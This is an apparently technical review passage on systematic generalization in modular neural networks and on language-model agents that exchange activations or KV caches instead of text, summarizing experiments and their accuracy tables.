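Even with the same training data, the arrangement of modules can make a large difference to how well a system handles new combinations. *Neural module networks* answer questions about images by assembling a network from a library of modules. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", one module finds the green object, another finds the 2, and a third compares their positions. The modules pass continuous vectors to one another without a learned codebook.

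D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared ways of dividing these networks. Their pictures showed handwritten digits in 450 combinations of identity, colour, size and brightness. They trained the networks on a limited set of these combinations and tested them on others.

The best networks had a separate image encoder for each group of questions, such as one for colours and one for digit identities. A single encoder for all questions did worse, and so did a separate encoder for every value, such as one for red and another for green. The design with an encoder for every value has the most encoders, so the number of parameters alone is unlikely to explain why one encoder per group did best. Dividing the encoder helped more than dividing the later stages. Accuracy on new combinations differed by up to about 15 percentage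 points between designs.

Mixing colour with shape does little to help an encoder that is used only for colour questions. This design limits each module's task rather than the messages it sends. It fits Qian and colleagues' finding that separating the inputs helped where a bottleneck did not.

In this experiment, using ten times as many images of the same combinations, 2.1 million in all, did not improve accuracy on new ones. The layout and the variety of combinations did affect accuracy.

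D'Amario and colleagues then divided the encoder of an existing network by question type and tested it on the *CLEVR* task in which cubes and cylinders swap colours:

| Test | One encoder | Encoders by question type |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| New combinations, all questions | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| New combinations, naming a shape | 40% | 52% |
| New combinations, naming a colour | 60% | 67% |
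| New combinations, comparing shapes | 89% | 79% |

The overall gain was about four points, but performance on familiar combinations fell by almost four points. The researchers also helped these networks considerably by supplying the correct sequence of parts for each question. The experiment shows that layout can matter without discrete messages, but it does not show that a network can find the right layout by itself.

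### Language models that exchange text or internal states

Language models that cooperate by exchanging text communicate through a narrow discrete channel. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 32-bit numbers can hold 131,072 bits, though the model may use only a fraction of that. If discrete messages were essential for coordination, replacing text with internal states should make these systems perform worse.

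Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model partway through its computation and replaced its vector for the last token with the corresponding vector from another model. In one game, the sending model read that Alice was at the Acropolis, and the receiving model had to name the country she was in. With two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2% without communication, 77% with text and 83% with activations. A single model that saw both prompts scored 86%.

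Sending activations did better than a text debate on five of seven reasoning and knowledge tests and tied on one. On the seventh, grade-school mathematics, it scored 64%, well below the debate's 75%. It used less than a quarter of the computation that the debate did.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) transferred the keys and values that one model had computed for a question to another model. A trained network, the *fuser*, merged them with the receiving model's own. Across three sending models, average accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the models communicated in text. In one pairing, the time per question fell from 1.6 to 0.45 seconds.

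Much of this gain may have little to do with communication. For a small receiver, we can average the accuracies that Fu and colleagues report on four tests:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Text from another model | 42.6% |
| Receiver fine-tuned without a partner | 41.5% |
| Fuser with a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Fuser with a different model | 48.0% |

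A second copy of the same model produced 9.5 points of the 11-point gain, although it had no new knowledge to contribute. The fuser's training and extra computation may therefore account for most of the improvement.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this concern by giving receivers the stored keys and values, or *cache*, from a different question. They mainly studied LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass their caches to one another. On standard benchmarks, the wrong cache usually worked about as well as the right one. On a medical test, replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache reduced it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache but hardly used its specific content.

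The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. The researchers paired made-up words at random, showed four pairings to the sender and asked the receiver about one. With the right cache, the main model answered every question correctly, while with a cache of irrelevant pairings it got 23% to 25% right, which is about chance. In the same kind of test, Cache-to-Cache's released fuser did not detectably transfer specific facts.

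Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing new combinations, because the pairings were new each time. It shows that continuous messages can convey unfamiliar pairings. But it did not withhold particular combinations of familiar parts from training, and neither did Ramesh and Li or Fu and colleagues. So their benchmark results do not show whether text or internal states generalize better to new combinations.

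Sending internal states also has practical drawbacks. The models must have compatible representations or a trained converter, and people cannot read the messages. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) note in *Latent Cache Flow* that Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same context, but cooperating agents often have different contexts. Their own adapter sends a summary of what the receiver lacks and takes 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache.

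Other work narrows these continuous channels again, mainly to save computation. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sends only selected parts of the cache, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer.

### What a bottleneck might still offer

Advocates of bottlenecks can accept that plain networks generalize with enough varied data and still argue that a bottleneck reduces the amount needed. *Compositional Attention* (2021) lists faster adaptation and better systematic generalization among the benefits of modular systems with a bottleneck. Redhardt and colleagues agree that architecture matters for data efficiency, since transformers needed less data than plain feedforward networks in their experiments. That result supports choosing a suitable architecture,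 but it doesn't show that a communication bottleneck helps, because neither architecture had one.

The argument is strongest where training cannot cover enough combinations. With ten attributes of ten values each, it takes at least 100 examples to cover every pair of values, 1,000 to cover every triple and a million to cover every group of six. If the correct answer depends on many attributes at once, collecting enough data soon becomes impractical, and a network would then need some built-in assumption about which parts can be treated separately.

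A bottleneck could supply such an assumption, but it could also remove necessary information. Suppose a robot must leave a particular box free for its second object. A controller that receives only the first instruction lacks the information to avoid that box. Wang and colleagues make this point about policies in which each stage receives only its own instruction. The designer therefore needs to know something about how the parts depend on one another before limiting what passes between them.

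Interpretability is a separate reason to prefer discrete messages. *Beyond tokens* recommends text where people need to inspect the exchange or where systems from different organizations must work together. People can't read learned codebook symbols directly, but these symbols can be easier to analyse than continuous vectors, as in the experiment with colliding balls.
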